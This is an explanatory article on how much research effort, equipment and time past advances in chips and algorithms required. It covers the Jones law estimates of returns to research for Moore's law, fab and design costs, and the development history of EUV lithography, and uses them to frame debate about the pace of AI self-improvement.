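# What past advances in computing hardware and algorithms cost in time, equipment and researchers

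## How progress and research effort are measured

Computing hardware has become faster and cheaper, and algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow, now need less computation for the same result. Both improvements required researchers, equipment and years of work. Economists and AI researchers have gathered figures on these inputs for semiconductors, chess programs, neural network training and several other fields, and compared them with the progress that followed.

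Much of the interest in such figures comes from wanting to know how long each improvement in machines will take if machines come to do the research. Past progress is only indirect evidence, because people did nearly all the research. But in some fields the amount of research grew several times over within a few decades, and there are records of how fast those fields progressed as it grew. If the pace barely changed while the number of researchers multiplied, that would suggest that a large supply of machine researchers might achieve less than their number implies.

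### Origin of the question

In a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described how machines might come to design better machines. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. People would educate this second machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance faster than ever from then on, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence probably had no upper limit.

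I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he concluded that the machine could design better ones and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. A better machine is a better designer, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, and nothing in the argument shows that the first effect outweighs the second. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in economic terms. Even if machines do all the designing, they argue, an explosion need not follow when ideas become harder to find or when a scarce input, such as computing power for experiments, holds the process back.

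In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treated the disagreement as a quantitative problem. The unknown is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a machine gains by working on better machines. He illustrated the idea with the nuclear pile that physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The Chicago pile ran at 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky wanted a simple process in which one ratio separates two very different outcomes, and said he was not arguing by analogy from uranium to intelligence.

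Yudkowsky also examined historical growth curves and found that they differ between fields. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant amount to a chess program's rating, whereas Intel's exponentially rising research spending accompanied exponential improvements in chips that outpaced the spending. He therefore wanted models of how progress depends on research effort. One of his examples was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a given area of chip. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had projected that the trend would keep to the same schedule even in an age of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that the trend depends on engineers, so faster engineers should speed it up. Kurzweil replied, on the spot, that the work might get harder at the same rate as the machines became more capable. Data on results alone cannot settle the disagreement, because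 both positions are consistent with the same curve. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, but he asked people of every opinion to specify their growth curves precisely enough for historical data to rule some of them out.

Katja Grace began collecting such data for MIRI in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good within half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She did not rely on the raw rates, though, because machine researchers may be more productive and more numerous than human ones. Instead, she wanted to know how much improvement one year of an intelligent person's time brings. But even when a chess program has a single author, outsiders do not know how many hours went into it or how many of its ideas came from other programmers, so most of her data concern results rather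 than effort.

### Computation, hardware and algorithms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine is. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a computer feeds it examples, compares its output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The run that produces the weights of a released model is called the final training run. Developers test ideas in other runs, and the computation those runs use is called experimental compute.

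Hardware price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed result. If an old method needs 10^21 FLOP to train a model to a certain accuracy and a new method needs half as much, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time for a GPT-2-level model by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026. *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI's announcement of Grace's survey, instead defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, so when price-performance and algorithmic efficiency both double, the same spending on machines reaches the same result in a quarter of the time.

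Analysts have to infer A, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes two ways to do so in machine learning. One is to choose a test and a target score, then track the resources needed to reach it. The other is to fit a formula that predicts performance from resources, then average the gains into a single figure. Neither is fully satisfactory, because a new method may save more computation in a large application than in a small one, or help on a narrow test but do little on a broad one. A method can also improve different kinds of efficiency, by reducing the computation needed to train a model, the computation needed to run it, or the number of training examples it needs. Epoch AI cautions in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that a theory about one of these kinds does not apply exactly to data about another.

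The choice of scale matters as much. Grace points out that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other. In machine translation, gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk, yet one more percentage point is arguably worth far more to a user at 90% accuracy than at 30%. For predictions about self-improvement, she suggests measuring output on the same scale as input. Erdil and colleagues offer a related rule for the equation below, which is to choose the form of A for which exponentially growing effort should eventually bring exponential growth.

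### Time, equipment and people

Research takes calendar time, equipment and people's work. These have no common unit, and one can only partly replace another. Ten researchers working for one year put in as many person-years as one researcher working for ten, but the ten may repeat each other's work, while the one can build on results from earlier years. Extra staff will not make a long experiment finish much sooner if it is waiting on a machine. Calendar time also has a separate role, because it is the quantity needed to answer the question about self-improvement. Analysts therefore treat people and equipment as inputs per year and measure progress per year.

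Money is an imperfect common unit for research effort because spending depends on prices as well as the amount of research. In a field that already spends heavily, doubling the budget may bid up salaries and buy less than twice the research. A common correction is to divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives a number of effective researchers. Erdil and colleagues note that even this can mislead, since the last person to join a field may be less productive than the average researcher.

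Research input is also hard to measure in AI because the price of computation falls rapidly and wages do not, so no existing price index fits. Cunningham and colleagues therefore take the growth rate of each input and weight it by that input's share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on staff, whose number grows 10% a year, and half on experimental compute, which grows 30% a year. Its research input then grows 20% a year. The weights are correct only if the laboratory divides its budget so that one more dollar would bring equal progress in either use. Laboratories would also need to publish their spending shares, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on some inputs, such as the computation that AI systems use when they help with research.

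Measuring research effort also requires deciding whose work to count. For a chess program, this could be the developers of the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from a lower base, which makes the same progress look like a poorer return on effort. Sometimes there is no workable boundary. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who wanted to include the falling price of light in a study of research productivity. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and the economists did not know how to construct a series that captured all the relevant research.

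### The Jones law of motion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of productivity in a whole economy. Other researchers have since applied it to single technologies, including computer hardware. Erdil and colleagues write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, so a value of 0.2 means A grows 20% a year. On the right, I is research input, measured by researchers, deflated spending, paper authors, tests, or computation for experiments, depending on the available data.

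The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up at a given moment when research input rises. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the pace by only 1.41, as happens when researchers duplicate or wait for each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further proportional gains become harder as the technology improves. If β is 0.5 and research input stays the same, doubling A lowers the growth rate to 71% of its earlier value. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed, and its value depends on the units used.

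Older theories of growth correspond to particular values of β and λ. If β = 0 and λ = 1, a research staff of constant size sustains the same growth rate forever. If both are zero, progress occurs regardless of research effort. If both are above zero, a constant staff produces ever slower proportional growth, and only a growing staff can maintain the rate.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research: the number of times output doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. Two growth rates are enough to calculate it in the simplest case. Suppose that A grows at a steady rate g_A and I at a steady rate g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β g_A while I^λ grows at the rate λ g_I, and their product holds still only if the two rates are equal. Hence λ g_I = β g_A, and

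r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

If a hypothetical technology's efficiency grows 20% a year while research effort grows 10% a year, then r = 20/10 = 2. At these rates, compounded continuously, effort doubles about every seven years and efficiency about every three and a half, so efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

An r of 2 is consistent with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 or with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, but the two pairs imply different timing. If research effort suddenly rose to twice its old trend and stayed there, efficiency would in the long run be four times its old path in both cases. It would reach twice the old path after about five years in the first case and about twelve in the second.

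The shortcut is also exact only under steady growth. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, especially when λ is small. Because it divides one growth rate by another, it gives a value for r even where effort had no effect on progress. Testing whether effort affects progress, and separating λ from β, requires statistical fitting and a longer data series, with at least four measurements of A.

When the output of research is also its input, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and decelerates if r is below 1. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on their own algorithms using a fixed stock of hardware c, which creates a software feedback loop. Let A measure how much research work a given amount of computation yields. Research input is then I = cA, and the Jones law gives a growth rate of θ c^λ A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ exceeds β and the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less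 time than the one before, and in the model A becomes infinite at a finite date. If r is below 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, which is the balance Kurzweil suggested for Moore's law. Epoch AI calls acceleration "foom" and deceleration "fizzle", following the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and notes two simplifications in the model. Hardware would probably not stay fixed, and more of it would speed research up. But progress may also depend on experiments, and if better software does little to reduce the computation they need, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

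## The researchers behind Moore's law

To judge between Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky on Moore's law, one needs to know how much work went into improving chips. Bloom, Jones and two other economists (2020) later estimated this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by comparing the progress of chips since 1971 with the research spending of the companies that make chips and chip-making equipment. They found that by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

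### Steady growth and rising research

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, carries many of them on one piece of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Companies often treated the next doubling, which no law of nature required, as a target and organised their research to reach it.

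Bloom and colleagues counted the transistors on a computer's central processor. A doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously (the natural logarithm of 2, 0.693, divided by two). The transistor counts since 1971 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so Bloom and colleagues assumed that research had produced constant growth of 35% a year throughout, instead of measuring each year's growth separately. They knew of claims that Moore's law had recently slowed, but pointed out that a slowdown would only strengthen their result.

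The economists used company accounts to measure research effort. Bloom and colleagues' working paper of September 2017 describes a sample of 11 manufacturers of chip-making equipment and 30 semiconductor companies from around the world, including early leaders such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. The economists converted each year's total research spending into effective researchers by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Money spent on laboratory equipment therefore counts as the researchers it could have hired. The method also allows for differences in talent, as long as pay reflects them. If a company hires the best people first and pays later recruits less, each later recruit adds less to the total.

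Conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung also did research on many other products. Bloom, Jones and colleagues therefore counted only part of each conglomerate's research budget, equal to the share of its patents in the semiconductor class (*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, 2019). Their main estimate includes the full research budgets of specialised chip companies such as Intel.

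On this measure, the number of effective researchers grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of effective researchers. Since they hold the growth rate constant, research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. If researchers had stayed as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold, and by 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling about every 40 days.

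Because output is fixed at 35%, the measured decline comes entirely from the spending figures, so the result is only as reliable as the count of research.

### Which companies to count

Bloom and colleagues' draft of January 2017, marked "preliminary and incomplete", put the increase in researchers at more than 75-fold in its abstract and at 78-fold in the text, or 10.1% a year. This was much larger than the increase given in the later versions, which covered the same years and assumed the same growth in transistors.

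The estimates differ mainly because they cover different companies. The draft left out AT&T, IBM, Toshiba, Hitachi, Philips, Siemens, Samsung and other large firms because the economists did not yet know how much of these firms' research concerned semiconductors. According to a note to the draft's results table, they were working on patent data to find out. By September they had added these firms, and the estimated increase fell to 18-fold.

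The draft missed most of the early research, which made the later growth look far too steep, a kind of error that both versions warn about. In 1971, when Intel was three years old, it accounted for 2.7% of semiconductor research according to the draft, but only 0.4% according to the September version. If the figure for Intel itself did not change, the estimated total for 1971 rose nearly sevenfold between the two versions, while the total for 2014 rose by only about half.

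The September version also reports how the result changes with other ways of counting. The last column of the table below shows r, the returns to research, which is 35% divided by the growth of research.

| Research counted | Increase in effective researchers, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Every company weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
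| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Chip companies in full, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Main estimate in the January 2017 draft | 78-fold | 10.1% | 3.5 |

The 8-fold estimate is lower mostly because companies like Intel expanded into other fields. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8% in 2010, so the main estimate probably includes much research that had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. The choice of wage matters less. The pay of equally able graduates may have risen faster than average graduate income because colleges came to admit a wider range of people. If it rose one percentage point a year faster, research grew 5.8% a year. Dividing research spending by GDP per person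 instead of a wage gives 5.6%.

The Intel figure led the blog Nintil to ask whether some companies had become worse at research. Intel's 347-fold increase is poor evidence about the industry, because Intel was a start-up in 1971, when the industry already employed many researchers elsewhere. Almost any successful start-up's research budget will grow enormously over four decades.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, asked what it would take to make the decline disappear. They began with the 8-fold estimate and supposed that half of the semiconductor research in 2014 was for products such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold increase. If the most gifted engineers had also moved into software, so that the typical semiconductor researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, no increase would remain. If ageing, bureaucratic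 companies had also made research twice as hard, Moore's law would need only half as many researchers as in 1971.

Guzey and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed had in fact stayed constant. They wanted to show that a few unmeasured factors could together outweigh the result. Only the reduction from 18 to 8 uses data on semiconductor research, and Bloom and colleagues had already made that calculation. Of the other points, the one about talent is the most serious, because wages may not correct for it. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, the engineer who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. If an exceptional engineer earns so little more than an ordinary one, a company can lose its best people without much change in its number of effective researchers.

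Unlike the other points, the one about bureaucracy is another explanation for the fall in research productivity rather than a reason to doubt it. The cause matters for predictions about machine researchers, who might avoid the delays of a large company but would still face whatever makes smaller transistors hard to build. The spending data cannot separate these causes. In a reply published with the essay, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

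Research in other fields may also have helped. A discovery in materials science, for instance, can improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. Such help makes the industry's own researchers look more productive than they were. This could explain a fall in their measured productivity only if the help was greater in the 1970s than later, and Bloom and colleagues knew of no evidence that it was.

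### What a constant staff would have achieved

Dividing the two growth rates gives r = 35/6.8, or about 5. The number of effective researchers doubled about every ten years, and in each of those decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled five times.

Predicting what happens when the number of researchers stops growing also requires λ, the immediate effect of extra research on the pace of progress. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1. They argue that wages already correct for less talented recruits, and that researchers are less likely to duplicate each other's work when a field expands gradually than when it doubles in a year. They also found no agreement among economists on a better value. They cannot estimate λ from their own data because they assume a constant output series, which has no faster or slower periods to compare with changes in research.

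With λ = 1, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Under the Jones law, the growth rate at constant research input falls to 2^(−0.19), or 87%, of its previous value each time A doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.14 times as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 2.0 years, the next three take 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 years, and the tenth takes 6.7 years.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of what the growth in staff achieved. If the industry had kept its research staff at its 1971 size until 2014, it would have completed about ten doublings instead of about 21. Transistor counts would have grown roughly a thousandfold, compared with about three-millionfold at the assumed rate. The industry used about six times as many researcher-years as a constant staff would have supplied, and completed about twice as many doublings.

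These times depend on λ and on how research is counted. As a check, Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with λ = 0.75, which reduces the annual fall in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. β is then 0.15 and r is still about 5, but each doubling takes only 1.11 times as long as the last. With the 8-fold estimate of research growth and λ = 1, each takes 1.10 times as long. The January draft would have given a factor of 1.22 and doubling times of 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 years.

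The balance that Kurzweil suggested for Moore's law requires an r of 1, and all the estimates in the table are well above that. Chip research got harder, but much more slowly than chips improved. If research input had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, the Jones law with these values would predict accelerating progress. This assumes that faster computers can do the work of more researchers, and leaves out the years and money that new factories require.

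The 18-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with such high returns because the size of the fall depends on both how much harder each advance makes the next one and how far the field advances. Semiconductors have the smallest β, which measures the first of these, of any case for which Bloom and colleagues report one, far below their value of 3.4 for the whole US economy. Productivity still fell quickly because companies kept increasing their research and so kept advancing the field. Bloom and colleagues think companies did this because better chips are useful almost everywhere, which made the advances worth their rising cost.

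### Transistors and the price of computing

The number of transistors on a chip is a convenient measure because manufacturers have counted them for decades. But it measures a component, whereas people who buy computers care about how much computation they get for their money. The number also rises when a manufacturer makes a larger chip, even if the transistors are no closer together.

The economist William Nordhaus compiled a much longer record on that basis in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), starting with calculation by hand. Computing performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, well before the first integrated circuit in 1958. An estimate of r that starts in 1971 therefore leaves out the rapid progress made with earlier technologies.

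Prices have also followed a less regular path in recent decades than transistor counts. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), the economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that shrinking transistors had cut the cost of making each one by an average of 20 to 30% a year, and found signs that progress had recently slowed. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work by Flamm on a shift in chip design from speed towards saving energy. Official American figures showed semiconductor prices barely falling, which also seemed to indicate a dramatic slowdown. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel disputed those figures in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018). They argued that Intel had changed how it priced its processors, and that prices had kept falling rapidly once they allowed for this and for improvements in performance. The measured size of the slowdown therefore depends partly on how economists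 adjust prices for quality.

The same difficulty affects another measure that Bloom and colleagues added in the 2020 version, the total factor productivity of American semiconductor manufacturing. This is the industry's output from a given combination of labour, equipment and materials. By this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of between 5 and 13 from 1975 to 2011, depending on how the economists counted conglomerates' research and whether they included equipment makers (results reproduced in Bui's 2025 slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*). The online appendix gives a β of about 0.3 for this measure, or an r of a little over 3. That is lower than the estimate from transistor counts, but if official prices understate the improvement in chips, so does total factor productivity, and the true r is higher.

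The most relevant chips for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. They found that the FLOP per second a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years, or every 2.1 years for the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically used. Dividing these growth rates, 28% and 33% a year, by the 6.8% growth in semiconductor research gives an r of about 4 or 5. The comparison is loose because the research series ends in 2014 and covers the whole industry, but it suggests that the high estimate of r is not just a product of counting transistors.

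### Percentages or transistors

Guzey and colleagues also object to the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues choose their units so that a constant flow of ideas produces a constant percentage growth rate. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Both calculations use the same transistor counts, so the counts cannot show which definition is right.

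Bloom and colleagues largely accept this. They call their definition convenient and write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. In their reply, they add that ideas have no natural unit and that they chose percentage growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards.

Guzey and colleagues make a stronger case against comparing fields. Life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade, so Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved instead of percentage growth. If economists choose for each field the scale on which its progress looks steady, measured research productivity will fall wherever the number of researchers rises, however fast the field is progressing. Bloom and colleagues reply that if rapidly growing research produces only steady progress in years, that confirms exponential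 growth is getting harder. Their reply answers the question in their alternative title, but the size of the decline in medicine still can't be compared with the size of the decline in semiconductors.

For chips alone, the two definitions of an idea are compatible and give the same r. In the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, percentage growth per researcher falls as A^(−0.2), while the number of transistors added per researcher rises as A^0.8. An engineer in 2014 therefore added far more transistors than one in 1971, but raised the count by a much smaller percentage.

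Percentages are the more useful scale for studying self-improvement. A computer that becomes twice as fast can run twice as many machine researchers, whatever its original speed. This fits Katja Grace's suggestion that output and input should be on the same scale. It is also hard to find another percentage measure that would reverse the result. Bui explains that research input in the cases Bloom and colleagues studied doubles every 10 to 15 years or faster, so research productivity would stay constant only if the growth rate of the alternative measure doubled just as often.

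Some economists count patents instead. *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes a study of American firms' patents over 45 years, which found that the average number of patents per unit of research had increased. The study covers the whole economy, not chips in particular. Patents per researcher can also rise while percentage growth per researcher falls, if the typical patent brings a smaller proportional improvement than it used to. An estimate of how quickly machines could improve their own hardware depends on the size of those improvements, which a count of patents does not measure.

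## Factories, machines and lead times in chip making

A better transistor adds no computing power until a factory can make it in large numbers. Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers from research budgets, which do not include the cost of factories. Yearly budgets also do not show how long researchers wait for equipment, test results or a new building. Machine researchers might think much faster than people, but they would face the same waits unless they found ways to shorten them.

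### The price of a factory

Chipmakers produce many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by adding one patterned layer after another. A large plant can hold 2,000 machines for this work, according to Semiconductor Digest. Machines make up 70 to 80% of the cost of a modern plant, according to a Construction Physics analysis reported by Quartz (2026).

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of building a chip plant doubles every four years. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2025), Gordon Moore attributed it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. The law fits Quartz's figures for the cost of a plant, which rose from about $4 million in the early 1970s to roughly $14 billion in 2015.

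Figures for the years in between and since show that the growth was much less steady. Moore (1995) wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that plants then under construction would cost more than $2 billion. For the newest generation, the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates a cost of $28 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. The "2nm" (2 nanometres) is a label for the generation and no longer matches the size of any part of the transistor.

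| Period | Cost of a leading-edge plant | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s to 1995 | $4 million to $2 billion | 2.6 |
| 1995 to 2015 | $2 billion to $14 billion | 7 |
| 2015 to about 2025 | $14 billion to $28 billion | 10 |
| Whole period | $4 million to $28 billion | 4 |

Rock's law therefore matches the average growth in plant costs over the whole period, but not the growth within each part of it. If costs had kept doubling every four years after 2015, a plant would have cost nearly $80 billion by 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has committed $165 billion to its Arizona campus, but that covers six plants as well as packaging and research facilities, so it comes to an average of at most $27.5 billion per plant.

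The plants also differ in size. Moore's figures were for a plant that processes about 5,000 wafers a week. The plant in IBS's estimate processes 50,000 larger wafers a month, or about five times the area of silicon in the same time. For a given area of silicon processed, the cost of a plant rose less than threefold in those thirty years, before correcting for inflation.

The price of single machines rose in a similar way. Moore recalled that a piece of equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first plant in 1968. In 1995 he expected a machine for printing circuit patterns to cost $12 million within a couple of years, a doubling every three years. It would process hardly any more wafers per hour than the earlier equipment, although each wafer had 16 times the area. In 2026 the standard machine for the finest patterns costs $200 million and its successor $400 million, according to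 The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. The price has thus doubled every six or seven years since the late 1990s.

Moore had come to think that money would limit the pace of progress at least as much as technology. Capital costs were rising far faster than revenue, and he did not expect the industry's sales to go much above 1% of world output. Sales are now about a trillion dollars a year, a little under 1% of world output.

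Others considered the worry about rising costs overdone. *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law*, a 2003 paper on the website Chip History, argued that the cost per transistor had kept falling even as plants became more expensive. In *Design Costs too high?*, Hutcheson points out that people already complained about costs in the 1970s, when a plant cost nearly $10 million, less than many single machines do now. Chipmakers still queue to buy the machines. The research firm SemiAnalysis says the cost per transistor was still falling at the 5nm and 3nm generations, but only for customers who buy wafers in large volumes.

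The industry could afford progress at its past pace, but a much faster pace would be harder to pay for. TSMC's capital spending is typically 30 to 50% of its revenue, according to Conversable Economist. If new generations arrived four times as often and each required as much new equipment as today, capital spending would be 120 to 200% of the same revenue. This is not a firm limit, because better chips would bring in more money and companies can reuse many machines. But the r of about 5 calculated from transistor counts comes from decades in which investment in factories grew along with research, so more researchers without more factories would probably achieve less.

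### The cost of a design

IBS also publishes widely quoted estimates of the cost of designing a large chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* puts the cost at $222 million for a 7nm chip, $436 million for 5nm and $650 million for 3nm. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* attributes about $314 million of that total to software and $154 million to verification, or checking the design for errors before manufacture. By these estimates, the cost nearly doubled from 7nm to 5nm, then rose by 49% from 5nm to 3nm and by 12% from 3nm to 2nm.

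The totals are doubtful. In 2018 IBS estimated the cost of designing a 5nm chip at $542 million, a quarter more than the figure above. Another article in Semiconductor Engineering objected that at such a price companies would make only two or three of these chips. SemiAnalysis also considers published design costs far too high. TechSpot notes that IBS acknowledges its 2nm figure applies to a company with no earlier designs to build on. Most companies that design advanced chips have earlier designs.

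If the proportions are right, software and verification account for nearly two thirds of the cost. Engineers do this work on computers, so AI systems could take over much of it without waiting for a factory. But engineers developing a new manufacturing process have to run wafers through real machines to find out whether it works. In TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux*, Hutcheson estimates that the cost of this research has grown by close to 30% per generation. He expects it to reach $8 billion to $10 billion for a generation whose early research is now starting.

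### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines print circuit patterns by projecting light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build up a chip. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. The industry used ultraviolet light for several decades, and by the 1980s engineers knew its approximate limits.

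Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows the technology from its beginnings in the 1980s. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, had read about a new kind of mirror for extreme ultraviolet light. In 1986 he showed the first images made with the technology at a physics meeting, but the audience seemed not to believe him. That year, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a similar project to the American government. The reviewers replied that nobody would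 ever need to print 0.1-micrometre features on silicon chips.

Funding for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography came slowly. DARPA, the American military research agency, began a programme on advanced lithography in 1991, and Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992. The Department of Energy paid for a national programme from 1994 but soon cut it. Intel then led a group of companies, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million in 1997 to continue the work of more than 100 researchers at the department's laboratories. Japan and Europe formed their own consortia a year later. An industry task force still ranked EUV only fourth among the possible successors to ordinary ultraviolet light.

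EUV LLC wanted a factory-ready machine in 2004, but it closed that year having built a prototype, with many problems unsolved. In 2001 the Dutch company ASML, which had joined in 1999, assigned a small group with modest resources to build its own prototype. It shipped two machines to research centres in 2006. Meanwhile, engineers had found ways to print much finer patterns with the older light, which made EUV less urgent. DARPA had ended its programme in 2005, after 14 years and an estimated $1 billion. At a conference that year, one speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

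ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV machine to Samsung in 2010, but customers sold no products made with EUV for another nine years. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own account, attributes the delay mainly to the light source, which was too weak to process wafers at an affordable rate. The team needed 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the source, after offering $2.5 billion for it in 2012. That year Intel also committed $4 billion to ASML, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each, to buy shares and fund further EUV work.

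Chipmakers also needed time for their own research. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, said they took one or two generations of chips to learn to use EUV machines, because masks, light-sensitive chemicals and design software also had to change. He had expected volume production in 2006, and admitted in 2019 that it had come 13 years late.

Nobody has a reliable total for the cost. The sums above overlap, and some paid for other things. ASML spent €7.0 billion on research in the five years to 2019 and employed more than 10,000 people in it, but they worked on all its products. The price of a machine rose at least tenfold between 2001 and 2026, although it was about the same in 2017 as in 2010:

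| Year | Price of an EUV machine |
|---|---|
| 2001 | $15–20 million, quoted for future delivery (VerWey) |
| 2003 | $50 million, expected (Laser Focus World's *Moore's Law thrives* (2003)) |
| 2010 | $120 million, pre-production model (VerWey) |
| 2017 | €100 million (DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML steps up R&D expenditure* (2017)) |
| 2026 | $200 million, or $400 million for the newest type (The Business Times) |

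More researchers could probably have saved much of the first decade, when small teams struggled to find anyone who believed in the idea. The industry would have gained little at the time, since the older machines still worked. The later years would have been harder to shorten. If a greater effort had produced the pre-production machine in 2004, EUV LLC's target year, instead of 2010, and the remaining work had still taken nine years, the first products would have appeared in 2013. That is 27 years after Kinoshita's images instead of 33.

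Faster researchers might have shortened those nine years too, because the problems with the light source came partly from not understanding it well enough. But the team had to test its ideas in full-scale equipment, and the chipmakers could only learn to use the machines by running wafers through them. The companies still needed seven years after 2012, although they had billions of dollars to spend.

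The next version, High NA, uses optics that accept light from wider angles and can print features about 40% smaller. It builds on the existing light source and has been developed faster. ASML shipped the first machine in 2023, and Intel was selling processors partly made with High NA by July 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). In 2022 ASML had expected volume production in 2025, so the delay was about a year.

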